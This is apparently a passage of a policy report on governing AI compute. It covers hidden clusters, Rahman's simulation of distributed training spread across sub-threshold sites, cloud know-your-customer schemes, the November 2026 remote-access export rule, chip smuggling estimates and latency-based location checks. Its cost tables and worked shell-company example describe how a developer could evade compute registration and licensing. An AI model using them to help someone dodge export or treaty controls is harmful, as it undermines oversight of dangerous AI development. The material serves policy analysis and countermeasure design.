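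Clusters below about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 10 megawatts, are much harder to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program by Joshua Clymer that identifies data centres in satellite images. It recognised every site above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four smaller ones. Four is a very small number, but cooling equipment offers a good physical explanation. A cluster of 10,000 H100s needs cooling towers or large chiller plants, which are unusual on such a small building. A cluster of 1,000 can use the same chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one of 100 fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. Electricity records help little at that size, because millions of commercial customers use similar amounts.

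A determined owner might also hide a much larger cluster, perhaps even on the seabed. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that an underwater cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents is technically feasible but would be extremely difficult to operate, because large training runs currently need so much hands-on maintenance. Authorities could also watch the few manufacturers of suitable pressure vessels and the ships that lay power cables. An underground site would be far easier to maintain. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although concealing one at the upper end would be hard.

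### Training without a large site

A developer may not need a large site. Rahman simulates training runs spread over many small clusters, each just under the registration threshold.

In ordinary training, thousands of chips process different parts of the data and combine their adjustments to the weights after every step. This requires fast connections, typically 400 gigabits per second or more. In 2023 Google researchers introduced a method called DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training) that needs far less traffic. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps, then sends the others a summary of how its weights have changed. The sites average these changes, update their copies and resume training.

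Rahman deliberately assumes difficult conditions for the developer. No site may exceed 16 H100-equivalents, the sites communicate over ordinary 100-megabit internet connections with a delay of a tenth of a second, and the run may last about two years at most. The run has a time limit because chips, algorithms and budgets improve, so a run that goes on too long will be overtaken by one that starts later. At today's rates of progress, the limit would be about four and a half months. Rahman assumes that a treaty like the one Scher and colleagues propose would slow progress enough to extend it to two years.

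The simulation starts with the total operations, 6ND, and multiplies them by an efficiency factor, η, to find how much compute in a single cluster would have achieved the same result:

C_local = 6ND × η, where η = η_H × η_comp × η_rep × η_act

- η_H is the loss from letting the copies train separately between exchanges. It equals 1 − α log₁₀(H), where H is the number of steps between exchanges and α shrinks as models get larger. For a model with 250 billion parameters and H = 50, α is about 0.05 and η_H about 0.91.
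- η_comp is the loss from compressing the updates, only about 1%.
- η_rep is the loss from averaging many copies, and is usually the largest. It ranges from 0.90 down to 0.15. Training is a bit like walking downhill in search of the lowest point, and if two copies descend into neighbouring valleys, their average may be on the ridge in between.
- η_act applies only when the model is too large for one site and several sites have to share a copy.

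These are the cheapest arrangements that Rahman found for four targets. The costs cover hardware but not electricity, buildings or staff.

| Target, in single-cluster FLOP | Sites | Hardware cost | η | Quality-adjusted FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ (proposed ban) | 2 | $1.6 million | 0.80 | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ (EU AI Act) | 34 | $31 million | 0.37 | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ (Llama 3.1-405B) | 625 | $441 million | 0.15 | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
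| 10²⁶ (California's SB 53) | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 0.39 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

The first row is unsurprising because Scher and colleagues calculate that a single unregistered cluster could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in two years. Two such clusters would reach that total sooner, or exceed it in the same time.

The quality-adjusted figures for the larger runs are much lower than the targets because small sites have little memory. For any amount of compute, there is an ideal balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from. A developer with small sites cannot fit a model of the ideal size into them, so it trains a smaller one on far more text than is efficient. In the largest case, the model has 180 billion parameters and is overtrained by a factor of 51. Rahman therefore multiplies the 10²⁶ FLOP by a further 0.21, which leaves 2.1 × 10²⁵. This means that $3.8 billion of hardware would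 produce a model about as good as one trained on a single cluster with the compute used for GPT-4 in 2023 and today's better algorithms.

Rahman considers this adjustment too pessimistic for modest overtraining, which developers often choose on purpose because smaller models are cheaper to run, but a factor of 51 is not modest. The adjustment does not affect whether the developer has broken the law, because a regulator would count every operation, useful or wasted, for a total of about 2.5 × 10²⁶ in the largest case. The adjustment does matter a great deal for misuse, which depends on what the finished model can do.

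### How far to trust the simulation

Nobody has published a distributed run anywhere near the upper end of this range. The largest published one, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about half the lowest target in the table. Rahman fitted the main efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model, then extrapolated to models up to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many copies.

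Covenant-72B provides some support for the simulation. Its developers compressed their updates 146-fold with negligible loss of quality, whereas Rahman had originally assumed only 16-fold compression, and the chips spent 94.5% of their time computing instead of waiting for data. But some of the simulation's assumptions favor the evader. Rahman assumes that the evader has tens of trillions of tokens of good text, more than anyone has yet gathered from the open web, and that no site fails or falls behind. More cautious assumptions about splitting a model into eight parts would reduce the quality-adjusted compute of a 2,000-site run by 49%.

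It seems safe to conclude that a developer could secretly cross 10²⁴ FLOP, and could probably cross 10²⁵ as well. The $3.8 billion figure is much less reliable, and Rahman acknowledges substantial uncertainty about exact values at the top of the range.

Criminals have little reason to hide a large training run by distributing it. At 10²⁵ FLOP, a distributed run costs about three times as much as the same run in one place, and a criminal who wants a model of that scale for fraud or malware can download Llama 3.1-405B instead. The loophole is more tempting to a well-funded developer facing an outright ban, or to a government that wants to cheat on a treaty it has signed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that if distributed training continues to scale, frontier runs could become physically undetectable within a decade.

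### Countermeasures

Rahman expects monitoring internet traffic to fail. Each site needs less than 40 megabits per second, which an ordinary household connection can carry, and encryption hides the content. The traffic can also be intermittent. In INTELLECT-1, an earlier run over the internet, the sites synchronised only once every 38 minutes, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025). Capping everyone's internet speed would hinder evaders more than monitoring would, but the harm to the public would be grossly disproportionate.

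A better idea is to register clusters by memory as well as speed. Some older chips have a lot of memory for their speed. For example, 50 Nvidia A100s stay below 16 H100-equivalents but hold 4,000 gigabytes, three times as much as 16 H100s, which is why the $441 million arrangement uses them. Rahman proposes a limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the memory of 16 H100s, and the current draft by Scher and colleagues includes it. The limit would reduce the largest model that fits in an unregistered site from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion and raise the cost of a 10²⁵ FLOP run by roughly half. It would not affect the cheapest and most expensive cases in the table, because both use sites of exactly 16 H100s.

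Chip tracking would do more to expose hidden clusters. Owners would report to a registry whenever they acquired, transferred or scrapped a chip. Since distributed training wastes compute, an evader needs more chips than an honest developer (about 75,000 H100s in the largest case) and has more trouble keeping them all unregistered. Future chips could also report their own location, but most chips already in use cannot, and an evader can combine old, untracked chips with new ones.

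Investigators can also look for hidden clusters by tracing spending. Banks already look for customers who split a large payment into small ones to avoid reporting rules, and forensic accountants could look for companies that split their chip purchases in the same way. Rahman thinks a private company in a market economy would struggle to hide hundreds of millions of dollars spent on chips, though a state could do so more easily.

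Whistleblowers become more useful as the number of sites grows, because hundreds or thousands of sites take many people to install and maintain, any of whom might talk. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10–30% of the resulting penalties. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate passed in 2026, would offer similar rewards for reporting violations of chip export rules, and Rahman would extend the idea to illegal training runs. A tip could lead to an inspection at short notice, and the equipment at one site might reveal the others. Rahman rates whistleblower programmes as highly effective against private evaders but weak against states.

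### Registers that reach universities and small firms

All of this becomes harder at 16 H100-equivalents, partly because so many owners are innocent. Nvidia's current GB200 NVL72 rack equals more than 160 H100s, so a university that bought just one would have more than ten times the limit. Poorer institutions will also be able to afford 16 H100-equivalents over time. Rahman cites an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys grows by 37% a year, which would halve the price of 16 H100-equivalents in a little over two years.

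Measures that depend on a cluster's size fail first, so satellites and power monitoring are useless for clusters this small. Financial investigation is not much better, since $1.6 million for two small clusters is an unremarkable equipment purchase for a university or start-up. Two clusters also need very few staff, so there may be no whistleblower. Routine inspections would be impractical because there are too many sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide above 0.1 megawatts, the power of about 100 H100s. By comparison, the United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear facilities 18 times a year.

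Sales records are more workable because a few manufacturers and server companies can keep them for thousands of buyers. But Scher and colleagues consider these records only somewhat useful for finding a country's own clusters of 100 H100-equivalents or fewer. The researchers would give authorities one day to find clusters above 10,000, ten days for those above 1,000, and two years for the smallest. The memory limit also remains workable, and Rahman's version exempts standard research workstations and eight-chip servers.

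The burden of a low registration threshold on a university depends on what registration requires. An annual form listing its chips would be a minor nuisance. Under the draft treaty, the university might have to move its rack to a monitored building and use it remotely, give 14 days' notice before transferring a chip, and have officials oversee the destruction of broken ones. Scher and colleagues do not think remote use is too much to ask, since many researchers already rent computers that way. Their view is reasonable if the alternative is the catastrophe they fear, but the requirements would be a heavy burden to impose just to make fraud slightly harder.

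Raising the threshold to 1,000 H100-equivalents would spare most of these owners and make the register easier to check. It would also help evaders. Rahman finds that the costs of large distributed runs rise much less steeply when each site can be bigger. A reasonable compromise would be to require a short declaration for small clusters, check it against sales records, and inspect mainly the large ones. This would catch careless owners and some dishonest ones, but probably not a government hiding a cluster.

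A register of large clusters would not prevent the misuse of a model that already exists. Barnett notes that containing a dangerous model after its release would require monitoring even smaller clusters. A list of owners also does not show who is using the chips, since a cloud company can register a huge cluster and rent it to customers it knows little about.

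## Identity checks and licences for rented computing power

Customers who can't buy a cluster of AI chips can rent one over the internet, usually by the hour, from cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft or from smaller firms that the industry calls neoclouds. A know-your-customer (KYC) check establishes who the customer is. Under a licence requirement, no provider may rent computing power to certain customers until a government agency approves.

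A licence rule needs some kind of identity check, because a provider cannot refuse a forbidden company without knowing which customers that company controls. But a government can require identity checks without refusing anyone, to learn who is training large models. A check reveals little about a customer's intentions, since a fraudster can have a genuine passport and a properly registered company.

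### A scheme borrowed from banks

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, took the idea from US banking law. Banks must identify their customers, find out who owns client companies, monitor accounts and report suspicious activity. Under the proposed scheme, compute providers would do much the same for their largest AI customers:

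1. The government sets a threshold in total FLOP, initially about the compute used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, and reviews it regularly.
2. The provider adds up each customer's use, with warnings at, say, 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer who reaches the threshold without completing the checks loses access.
3. The provider collects proof of incorporation, a tax number and the names of directors. It also collects the home addresses, nationalities and dates of birth of key staff and "beneficial owners", meaning anyone who substantially controls the company or owns at least 25% of it. It compares all this with government registries.
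4. The customer explains in general terms what the compute is for and whether it will sublet any.
5. The provider compares the customer with "high-risk" profiles written by the government and reports any match. Warning signs include money of unclear origin, internet addresses in a country of concern, and a request for far more compute than today's best models need.
6. The provider keeps records, watches for changes in use and cuts the customer off if the government orders it to.

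They also propose a narrow rule under which organisations on the Entity List, a US register of foreign bodies that exporters may not freely supply, could not rent compute above the threshold without a licence. They advise against a general ban on Chinese customers.

The second step is mostly arithmetic on the customer's bill. An H100 at top speed does about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour, so a run the size of GPT-4's (2 × 10²⁵ FLOP) needs at least 5.6 million chip-hours, or 4,000 chips for 58 days. Chips run well below top speed in real training, so the bill shows only the maximum compute a customer could have used. Customers also use compute for experiments, and Egan and Heim estimate that a project may use two to four times as much compute as its final training run. A provider would therefore flag some customers too early, which does little harm if they only have to fill in a form.

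They expect few borderline cases because most customers use very little compute and a few use enormous amounts. Orders for thousands of chips also go through sales staff, who already want to know whether the customer can pay. Both arguments were strong in 2023 but are probably weaker now. GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million to train, but at the rates implied by Epoch AI's figures for Grok 4, a run of that size costs about $20 million.

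Egan and Heim deliberately leave ordinary criminals outside their scheme. They acknowledge that some smaller models already raise concerns about chemical weapons and cyberattacks, but they think a threshold low enough to cover those models would produce too much information to be useful. They also leave inference for later work.

### What a provider can infer from the bill

A provider could read a customer's data to check what the customer says it is doing, but many customers would leave. Some providers sell "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for them to read the data. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, argue that providers can use non-confidential information that they mostly already have to learn how much compute a job has used and what type of job it is, such as large-scale training or inference.

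A provider can calculate how much computing power a customer has used from the number of chips, their speed and the hours billed. To distinguish training from inference, Egan and Heim suggest looking at how the customer has asked for the chips to be connected, and they mention network traffic patterns as a subject for research. A large training run typically keeps thousands of closely connected chips busy day and night for weeks. Inference can run on many small groups of chips that exchange little data with each other, and it tends to slow down when users are asleep. If a customer says it is running a chatbot but orders 8,000 chips with the fastest available connections, the provider has good reason to ask questions.

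Reinforcement learning blurs the distinction between training and inference, because generating the model's attempts is inference. The bigger limitation is that neither the amount nor the type of computation shows its purpose. Training on virus genomes may look much like training on novels, and a server writing phishing emails looks like one writing advertisements.

Heim and colleagues want providers to secure AI systems, keep records, verify what customers are doing and enforce the rules. Enforcement is easier when chips are rented rather than sold, because a cloud company can end a rental within minutes, while a manufacturer cannot take back a chip that has left the country. Egan and Heim saw this as a reason to let Chinese companies keep renting under supervision.

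### From identity checks to licences

In January 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that administers US export controls, issued an opinion that the controls did not cover computing power supplied through the cloud. It reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The opinion became much more important after the US restricted chip exports to China in October 2022, because Chinese organisations could still rent access to the chips they could no longer buy.

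Reuters reported in August 2024, from public tender documents, that Shenzhen University had spent 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) on an Amazon Web Services account to use servers with Nvidia A100 and H100 chips. The university went through a Chinese intermediary, and the documents did not describe the project. At $2 per chip-hour, the money would buy 14,000 H100-hours, enough to run eight chips for ten weeks. That is about 3 × 10²² FLOP, roughly one seven-hundredth of GPT-4's training compute. Amazon's prices at the time were higher, so the money would have bought less. The case shows how easy it was to rent restricted chips, but the university's account would have been far too small to trigger Egan and Heim's checks.

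Egan and Heim describe a July 2023 bill that would have banned cloud access to controlled chips for users in China or Macau. The Commerce Department started with identity checks, proposing in January 2024 that US cloud providers and their foreign resellers verify who their foreign customers were. Providers would also have to report any foreign customer training a large model that could assist malicious cyber activity. Commerce could exempt a provider from the identity checks if the provider had a good programme for deterring abuse.

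The identity checks in this proposal came from an order President Trump signed in January 2021 to deal with foreign hackers who rented American servers. The checks had no compute threshold, so they would have applied to a hacker with one small server as well as a laboratory with thousands of chips. This made the proposal more relevant to everyday misuse than Egan and Heim's scheme. But Commerce had not issued a final rule by January 2025, when Trump returned to office and revoked Executive Order 14110, the basis for the reporting of AI training.

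A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would bring remote access itself under export law. The House of Representatives passed one version in 2024 and another in January 2026. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, still listed the bill as upcoming legislation in December 2026.

In May 2026 the bureau confirmed that its licence requirement for advanced chips covers the subsidiaries of Chinese companies wherever they operate, according to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026). A Chinese company's subsidiary in another country therefore needed a licence to buy these chips, but it could rent thousands of them there without one.

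### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It is an interim final rule, so it applies while the public is still commenting on it. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the bureau to issue it, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

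Some accounts describe the rule as treating remote access as an export, but the licence requirement actually applies to the chips. Anyone who exports advanced chips, re-exports them or transfers them within a foreign country needs a licence if three conditions hold:

- They know that the chips will go into a data centre that serves a company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or in "Country Group D:5". These are the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran.
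- The data centre will provide more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), directly or indirectly, to such companies.
- The compute is for something other than a commercial recommendation system, such as the ones that online shops and social media companies use.

Officials decide applications case by case. In export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly likely, and officials can infer it when a seller deliberately avoids finding out. Sellers and data centres must therefore investigate who owns their customers, so the licensing rule creates a form of know-your-customer (KYC) check as a by-product.

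The requirement also covers later changes of use. If a data centre opens with only European customers and later wants to give a Chinese company more than the limit, it needs a licence then. The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that this applies even if the chips' current holder had no part in the original sale. Data centres that were already providing such services have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster calls some of the government's assertions about these earlier arrangements contestable, which is understandable given the bureau's own 2009 opinion.

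A second part of the rule requires licences for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of diversion. US-owned companies are exempt if the exporter files reports, which are due monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The rule also formally rescinds the Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule, which was never enforced.

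#### How much hardware the limit allows

TPP multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100 this gives:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP

Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,800 gives about 760 chips. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same processing speed, and the Bureau of Industry and Security elsewhere lists it among chips below 21,000 TPP, which fits. Nvidia's published speeds give these figures for larger units:

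| Hardware | TPP of each unit | Units needed to reach the limit |
|---|---|---|
| H100 chip | 15,800 | About 760 |
| Server with eight H100s | 127,000 | About 95 |
| GB200 NVL72 rack (72 chips) | 2.9 million | Just over 4 |
| GB300 NVL72 rack (72 chips) | 4.3 million | Just under 3 |

A Chinese company can therefore rent up to two of the GB300 racks, which take up a few square metres of floor in a large data centre, without anyone needing a licence under this part of the rule.

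Unlike Egan and Heim's threshold, the limit applies to computing speed, so a customer can still accumulate a lot of compute over time. At the efficiency of Grok 4's training, 760 H100s would reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in about nine months and 10²⁶ FLOP in about seven and a half years. That rate is enough to train a useful model but too slow to compete at the frontier.

The limit applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones. Data centres are linked if they are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Without this provision, a provider could stay under the limit by serving one customer from ten buildings with 700 H100s in each. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to check whether those sites count together, and to consider separating the compute that serves customers from the listed countries. It also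 recommends that companies comment on how the bureau adds up the compute, so this part of the rule may change.

#### Headquarters instead of intent

The Bureau of Industry and Security lists cyber-espionage, disinformation and the development of weapons of mass destruction among the kinds of misuse it wants to prevent, but the rule applies to customers based on where they are headquartered. A Chinese carmaker that wants 1,000 H100s to train a driving model needs a supplier with a licence, while a Dutch company that wants the same chips to generate fraudulent adverts doesn't. Officials can consider intent when they review an application, but they will only see applications involving companies from the listed countries.

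This is a reasonable way to slow a rival state's AI programme, and it could hinder a hacking or weapons project run by a large organisation in one of those countries. But it burdens many legitimate customers and doesn't apply to most people who intend harm.

### The first two weeks

Suppliers quickly became more cautious than the rule requires. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*, relays a CNBC report, based on two unnamed sources, that companies selling Nvidia chips now refuse to supply any neocloud that will rent even part of the chips' capacity to Chinese firms. Nvidia's earlier policy was to refuse customers who rented more than half their chips to Chinese firms. Thousands of Nvidia's B300 chips have gone up for resale, and their rental price has fallen by about 7% in a month.

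Nanos and colleagues cite a report by the Korean outlet Chosun Biz that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. Banks have also reportedly suspended loans for related projects. It is hard to tell how much of this is due to the limit on remote access, because the same rule requires licences for shipping chips to those countries.

The largest figure so far is $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule. This SemiAnalysis estimate is reported in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary that labels its own story as single-source. The estimate is better evidence of disruption than of permanent loss, because it includes delayed contracts that may resume if a licence is granted. Some of the capacity will also find other customers, since Stan reports that Asian data centres are already seeking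 American buyers.

There is even less evidence about the effect on Chinese developers. In November *The Business Times* reported, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas chips. This is a second-hand forecast from a company with a stake in the policy, and it assumes a total loss of access, while the rule still allows rentals below the limit and under licence. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese laboratories may move their training to China and run their finished models abroad.

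If the Moonshot forecast is right, the rule could also give defenders more time to prepare for misuse, because Moonshot publishes the weights of its leading models and would release them more slowly. Legitimate users would have to wait longer too.

### A shell company with four providers

Suppose a Chinese company wants to use 2,000 H100s without anyone applying for a licence. It pays a nominee to register a company in Ireland, and that company rents 500 chips from each of four unrelated providers.

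Each provider supplies about 7.9 million TPP, well below the limit. If a provider has no other customers from the listed countries, it needs no licence even if it discovers who owns the Irish company. Splitting the order therefore makes the shell company almost unnecessary. The customer could connect the four clusters over the internet, which might make them "linked" in the legal sense, but the providers wouldn't necessarily know. The shell matters more if the company rents all 2,000 chips from one provider, which then has to trace the ownership back to China.

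Customers could also evade Egan and Heim's scheme by splitting an order among several providers, if each provider counts only its own share. Bank customers split deposits in the same way to stay below a $10,000 reporting limit, and Congress eventually made this practice, called structuring, a crime. Egan and Heim propose that compute providers share information to detect split orders. US competition law may restrict this, although the authorities have accepted that companies can share information about cyber threats. The providers could also use private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find which customers they share without revealing the rest of their lists.

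Sharing names would expose the Irish company, but a more careful evader would register four companies, and only ownership records would connect them. Egan and Heim hoped that a US requirement for companies to disclose their owners, which began in January 2024, would help. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, so the requirement is now much less useful. Spot checks by investigators are more promising, at least while few customers rent on this scale. The scheme would also let the government reward whistleblowers, and a nominee or an employee might well report the evasion.

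Training across four sites would cost the evader some efficiency, but probably much less than in Rahman's simulations of far smaller sites.

A criminal could run an open-weight model for fraud on eight rented H100s, which cost about $16 an hour at the rate used above and fall far below both thresholds. Only an identity check that applies however little a customer rents, like the one Commerce proposed in 2024 for foreign customers, would cover this. The criminal might use a stolen identity or a careless reseller to avoid the check, but even a false account leaves payment details and internet addresses that investigators can follow.

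### Privacy, cost and lost business

The checks do not require providers to read anyone's code or data, which weakens the privacy objection. Providers already hold billing records, and companies have usually given their ownership details to a bank. But a provider would also hold the home addresses of its customers' owners, and sharing information between competitors would spread some customer information further. Verifying what a customer is really doing would intrude more on privacy. Egan and Heim expect industry to react strongly to such an intrusion, and compare it with Apple's dispute with the FBI in 2016.

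The cost of compliance in banking gives critics a good argument against customer checks for computing power. Egan and Heim cite estimates that financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial-crime compliance in the United States in 2022, and $274.1 billion worldwide. They reply that their scheme would affect only a few customers of a few very large providers, who can afford it. This reply is convincing if the threshold is around GPT-4's training compute, but it would not justify a full investigation of everyone who rents a server. Their suggestion of a quick identity check for all customers, with a full investigation only above the threshold, is a better approach.

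An inexpensive identity-check scheme could still fail if regulators did not enforce it. Between 1972 and 1985, US regulators did not enforce the reporting rules for banks, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. Egan and Heim therefore want a dedicated unit in the Commerce Department and penalties large enough to deter non-compliance.

The competitiveness objection applies mainly to licences. Egan and Heim warned that if the US banned Chinese customers, its cloud companies would lose business, China would be pushed to develop its own technology, and American officials would lose sight of what those customers were doing. The November rule partly avoids the loss of business because it also covers American chips in foreign-owned data centres, so customers cannot escape it by choosing a non-US cloud company. It does nothing to reduce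 the pressure on China to develop its own technology, and may make Chinese chips more attractive to Chinese firms. Stan reports that China has threatened countermeasures.

Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies may also legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad, since the chips never leave the country. This looks like a large loophole if the aim is to limit China's total compute, but it is less worrying for preventing misuse, because American officials can inspect those data centres and a court can order their owners to shut them down.

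## Export controls, location checks and limits built into chips

Governments can also control the chips themselves. An export control requires a seller to get permission before shipping a chip to certain countries or buyers. A location check can confirm, months or years later, that the chip is still where it should be. A technical limit restricts what the chip can do, for example by slowing it down when a licence expires. Export controls have existed for years, location checks are close to ready, and most technical limits exist only as designs.

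A licence to export a chip to Malaysia does little to control where the chip ends up if nobody can tell whether it stayed there. A location check can reveal that the chip has moved to Shenzhen, but it does not switch the chip off. Many people who support export controls therefore also want location checks and limits built into chips.

### Four years of export controls

The US restrictions on selling AI chips to China, which began in October 2022, are the best available test of whether a government can deny compute to a determined buyer. The result has depended partly on how much compute the government wanted to deny. After officials tightened the rules in October 2023, Nvidia designed the H20 chip to comply with them. Chinese buyers imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, with the combined processing speed of about 220,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). An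 H20 has only about 15% of an H100's processing speed but more memory, which makes it good for inference.

In April 2025 the US government required a licence to export the H20 as well. It lifted this restriction in July, and China then restricted H20 imports. In December 2025 the US began to allow sales of the more powerful H200. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that about 40,000 H200s have since entered mainland China.

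The most ambitious control was the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last days, in January 2025. It would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, with countries sorted into tiers, and new controls on some model weights. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that it would not enforce the rule. According to Morrison Foerster, companies then spent a year and a half unsure which parts still applied. In November 2026, the bureau rescinded most of the rule and removed the export classification for model weights, at the same time as it restricted remote access. Worldwide licensing might have made it harder to smuggle chips through third countries, but the bureau never enforced it, so there is no evidence either way.

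### How many chips got through

In May 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. But on 3 December 2026, according to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026), he told a Senate committee that he believed smuggling was happening, so the dispute is now about its scale.

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about a third of China's AI compute and 3% of the world's. Every smuggled chip has to leave the legitimate supply chain and then find a buyer in China, so the researchers estimated both flows and combined them:

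- For chips leaving the supply chain, they added up the cases in indictments and news investigations, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. They reduced this for false allegations and for chips that may never have arrived, then raised it for smuggling that nobody has detected. The result was about 530,000.
- For sales in China, they multiplied the number of dealers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (204 to 12,000), and added an allowance for chips that bypass dealers. The result was about 700,000.

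The range is so wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is discovered. The researchers assume it could be anywhere from 10% to 80%.

SemiAnalysis gives a higher figure. In *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) write that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China, not counting chips like the H20. The number comes from the firm's commercial model of where every AI chip goes, and they give no range. Sastry and colleagues put 20,000 H100s at 25 megawatts, or 1.25 kilowatts each, so 1.5 gigawatts would power about 1.2 million H100s. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converts the 1.5 gigawatts to as many as 1.5 million chips.

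Epoch AI also compares its result with two earlier estimates, one from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and one from the newsletter ChinaTalk.

| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
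| Patel and colleagues | To November 2026 | More than 1.5 gigawatts | None given |

If the chips are all H100s, the SemiAnalysis figure is nearly twice Epoch AI's central estimate, but it covers most of an additional year and still falls within Epoch AI's range. If many are newer chips, which do more computing per watt, the figure could exceed that range. Epoch AI's figure is easier to check because its method and sources are public.

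Trade statistics also suggest smuggling on a large scale. According to Nanos and colleagues, China records 75 times more server imports from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan records as exports to China. Some of the gap is innocent, because China records where goods were made, Taiwan records where it ships them, and the category includes ordinary servers. But servers that reach China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000, far more than ordinary servers. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, finds that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. At the prices in the largest US smuggling indictment, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 100,000 chips.

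That indictment concerns $2.5 billion of servers made by Supermicro. According to Grunewald, the buyer was reportedly a little-known firm in Bangkok. The servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts, and Thailand's data centres have a few hundred megawatts in total. A supplier who had asked where the buyer would install and power them might have stopped the sale. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that investigates illicit networks, lists purchases by universities as another route.

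The controls have made compute scarcer in China but have not cut it off. Epoch AI puts black-market prices at perhaps 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's. That markup is a serious cost for a company that wants 100,000 chips, but it matters much less to a small group. In 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* counted more than 70 dealers, many handling dozens of chips a month, and selling restricted chips is legal within China. Eight H100s cost about $250,000 in 2025, so a criminal gang in China might have had to pay $500,000, or it could have rented them instead.

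### Proving where a chip is

Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, shows how hard it is to find chips after a sale. Grunewald reports that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but that Nvidia's audit in late 2025 found only about 86,000. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips. Megaspeed denies smuggling. If the chips had a reliable way to verify their location, nobody would need to inspect warehouses to settle the question.

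The leading proposal uses the time a signal takes to travel. A trusted organisation runs "landmark" servers at known places, and a check works like this:

1. A landmark server sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back.
3. The server confirms that the signature belongs to that chip and measures how long the reply took.

No signal travels faster than light, so if the round trip took a time t, the chip's distance d from the server has a maximum:

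d ≤ c × t / 2

Here c is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second. Suppose a company buys H100s for a data centre in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres from a landmark server in Singapore, and a reply takes 6 milliseconds:

300,000 × 0.006 / 2 = 900 km

The chip must be within 900 kilometres of Singapore, which rules out mainland China. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, could not reply in less than 17 milliseconds. In practice it would need at least 26, because light travels about a third slower through optical fibre.

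If the reply takes 40 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 6,000 kilometres away, in Kuala Lumpur, Shenzhen or Beijing. A slow reply only gives investigators a reason to look, since the chip may have moved or the network may just be slow. A fast reply is enough to clear a chip of suspicion, because owners can add delay to make it seem further away but cannot make it seem closer.

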